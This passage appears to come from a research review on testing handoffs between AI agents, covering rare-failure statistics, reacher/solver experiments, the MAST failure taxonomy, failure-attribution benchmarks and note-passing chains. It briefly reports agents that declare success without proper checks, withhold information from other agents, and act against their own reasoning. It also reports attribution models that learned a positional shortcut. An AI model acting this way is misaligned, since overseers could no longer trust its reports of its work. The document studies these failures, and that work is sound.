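Measuring rare failures takes many more runs. Suppose the sender had already made a payment in all 200 handoffs, and no receiver repeated it. If the true duplicate rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no duplicates is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%, so the experiment can't rule out a rate close to that. A company with 10,000 such handoffs a month could still make almost 150 duplicate payments. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the experimenter would need about 3,000 runs without a duplicate.

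### Getting close and finishing

A run can fail because the first model never made useful progress or because the second model wasted the progress it inherited. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) separated these causes by swapping two versions of the same model partway through a task. One version had learned by imitating demonstrations. The other had also been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

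The main experiment used 30 household tasks from the ALFWorld text simulation, with four runs of each. The first model, called the reacher, had 48 actions to reach a state exactly two actions from success. Software confirmed the distance by trying every possible pair of actions. Each version then took over as the solver from an identical copy of that state, with two actions to finish. If the reacher never got that close, the run counted as a failure for both versions.

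| Reacher | Solver | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations only | 5.8% |
| Demonstrations only | With reinforcement learning | 12.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | Demonstrations only | 48.3% |
| With reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning | 79.2% |

Each success rate is the share of runs that got within two actions, multiplied by the share of those that the solver finished. The version with reinforcement learning got that close in 82.5% of its runs, and the solver finished 96.0% of those, so its success rate in the last row is 0.825 × 0.960 = 79.2%. The other version got that close in only 13.3%, mostly because it kept repeating actions that changed nothing.

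Reinforcement learning also made the model better at finishing tasks. Starting from the same 115 states, the model succeeded in 95.7% of cases with reinforcement learning and 56.5% without it. There were 45 cases where only the version with reinforcement learning succeeded and none where only the other version did. On another set of rooms, those counts were 41 and 10. Many of the states came from the same tasks, so Liu and Qian resampled whole tasks instead of using McNemar's test. They estimated an advantage of 39 percentage points in the main experiment, with an interval from 30 to 48.

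Leaving out the runs where the reacher never got close would have changed the conclusion. Over all runs, the better solver added 30.8 points after the better reacher but only 6.7 after the worse one. Among the runs that did get close, it added 37.4 points after the better reacher and 50.0 after the worse one. This second comparison is unreliable because the worse reacher got close only 16 times. It also measures something different, because it doesn't account for how rarely that reacher gave the solver anything to finish.

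The solver never took over stuck runs, which are the ones people most often want to hand over, so the low success rates after the worse reacher do not show whether a better model can rescue them. A second experiment, on 180 travel-planning tasks, comes closer to an ordinary handoff because the solver took over every run just before the reacher's last step. With the largest models tested, the better solver raised success from 20.0% to 29.4% after the worse reacher, and from 38.9% to 58.9% after the better one. As in the coding experiments, the better solver did much worse when it followed the worse reacher. All the solvers received the full history, so neither experiment tests handoff notes.

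### What labels on finished runs can show

Controlled comparisons are expensive, so many researchers read the records of finished runs and label what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) introduced an influential set of labels, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), developed from a close reading of 150 records. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

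Human annotators applied the labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its agreement with human experts was lower, at 0.77.

Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of the failures. This is a share of failures and doesn't show how often handoffs fail, because nobody counted the handoffs that went well. Much of the group also doesn't concern handoffs. Its largest part, 13.2 percentage points, is agents reasoning towards one action and then taking another, which an agent can do on its own. Withholding information from another agent, the label closest to a bad handoff note, accounted for only 0.85%. The true figure may be higher, since a reader can easily miss what an agent knew but did not pass on.

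The labels also reflect the systems that Cemri and Pan studied, in which agents shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some labels, such as loss of the conversation history, don't apply to agents that each keep a private record.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) later applied MAST to ITBench, a benchmark that includes diagnosing faults in large computer systems. They labelled 310 runs by agents built on three models. Failed runs had an average of 2.6 kinds of failure with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, while Gemini never did.

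Sebin and colleagues also labelled successful runs, and more than 90% of Kimi's contained repeated steps. An engineer who read only the failed runs might have blamed the repetition for the failures, although rechecking a measurement is often right during a fault. In contrast, Gemini declared success without proper checks 52% more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

Sebin and colleagues call poor checking a fatal flaw, but their comparison can't show that poor checking caused the failures. A difficult fault could make an agent more likely both to fail and to check its answer badly. Their summary also lists incorrect verification among the problems agents can recover from.

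Cemri and Pan tested two design changes to multi-agent systems, which raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%. These tests show that design affects success, but they don't confirm that the label on any particular run correctly identifies why it failed.

Labeling the right step is also hard. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models that received the same outputs and definitions still disagreed about why runs failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks that test whether a model can find the step that caused a failure. On failures that agents made by themselves, GPT-4.1 found the right step 54.5% of the time.

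Higher scores on these benchmarks can be misleading. Researchers inserted an error into each of 311 runs, which accidentally stopped the agent from recording its reasoning afterwards. As a result, the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in 99.7% of runs. Models trained on the labels for these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. The models had evidently learned to identify the faulty step by where the reasoning stopped.

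Even a consistent label describes only what accompanied a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about the cause needs an experiment in which the researcher restores the state, changes only the suspected part of the history and lets the agent continue. For example, if a note calls a missing approval a formality, the researcher could correct that sentence and see whether the receiver still sends the summary. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers software that reruns individual steps for such experiments, though its validation used only artificial examples with known causes. MAST is most useful for choosing which experiments to run first.

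### Several handoffs in a row

Most experiments stop after one handoff, but long projects can involve hundreds. Li and colleagues point out that if one receiver wrongly reports a step as complete, the next may skip it. They suggest following a task through several receivers to see where a false record first appears and whether anyone corrects it.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied chains of eight agents in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. Each game awarded up to five marks for progress.

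All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth game, the chain had reached the level a single agent reached after two and a half to four games. To find out why, Liu changed what the players and the note writers could see. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the last four games, for the ten games where the chain did worst.

| How experience passed from game to game | Average marks |
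|---|---|
| One agent remembered everything | 4.24 |
| A new agent each time received the full record | 4.29 |
| A new agent received a note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent received a note based on the previous note and the latest game | 1.65 |

Changing the agent did no harm. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, about 70% of the total loss. This is probably because some rules become clear only after several games. An early player who doesn't recognise a clue's importance leaves it out, so later players can't combine it with other clues.

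Liu selected these ten games because their losses were large, which exaggerates the problem. Across all 56 games, the chain lost 0.64 marks, and basing the notes on the full record recovered 0.39 of them.

Writers preserved correct facts more often than they corrected wrong ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact survived into the next note 89% of the time. A wrong one survived 60% of the time, and the next writer corrected it only 16% of the time. This partly answers Li and colleagues' question about false records, although the facts were rules of a game, not reports of completed work.

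Success rates alone would have hidden much of the loss. The four weaker models completed only 4% to 17% of the later games in the chain, and 10% to 27% with full memory, so Liu relied on the marks for partial progress. Tests of difficult handoffs need a similar measure, because success rates can't show the effect of a bad note on a receiver that would fail every task anyway.

These losses may be smaller in practice. KC and Budathoki's notes were several times longer, and when Liu allowed 1,500 characters, the chain's score on the ten worst games rose from 1.65 to 3.83. Each player also began a new version of the game, so the experiment tested how agents pass on what they have learned, not how they continue unfinished work. The results are still a good reason to keep the full record and write each new note from it, especially since storage is cheap.

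### Live systems and human receivers

Researchers can copy a simulated shop and let six receivers continue the same order, but they can't do this with a real customer. Prices change, other people use the system, and a repeated payment takes real money. Even on their test computers, Hu and colleagues had to switch off automatic updates and notifications before replaying recorded actions would reliably produce the same state.

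A company could instead randomly assign different kinds of note to its real handoffs, much as Taobao randomly assigned workers to supervise an AI agent. This gives a fair comparison without any copying, but it produces only one result per task. As the worked example shows, a difference that is clear with paired tasks can be uncertain without them, so the company would need many more handoffs.

People pose a further problem because an experimenter can't reset them. Someone who has taken over a task once will remember it, so each briefing needs either a different person or a different task, and both add variation. *Omo* describes a planned study that would give each participant several small projects and compare three interfaces, with participants returning after a short break and again the next day.

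Takeovers are also rare in ordinary work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports 588 tasks for which participants recalled the most serious difficulty and how they dealt with it. In 35.2% of the tasks, they gave the agent more context or clearer requirements. They took over the work in only 0.7%, about four tasks. At that rate, a researcher would need nearly 29,000 tasks to observe 200 takeovers. The true rate may be higher, since participants described only one difficulty per task. Researchers will probably still have to stage most takeovers, as they do in driving simulators. People may behave differently in staged takeovers because the unfinished work isn't their own.
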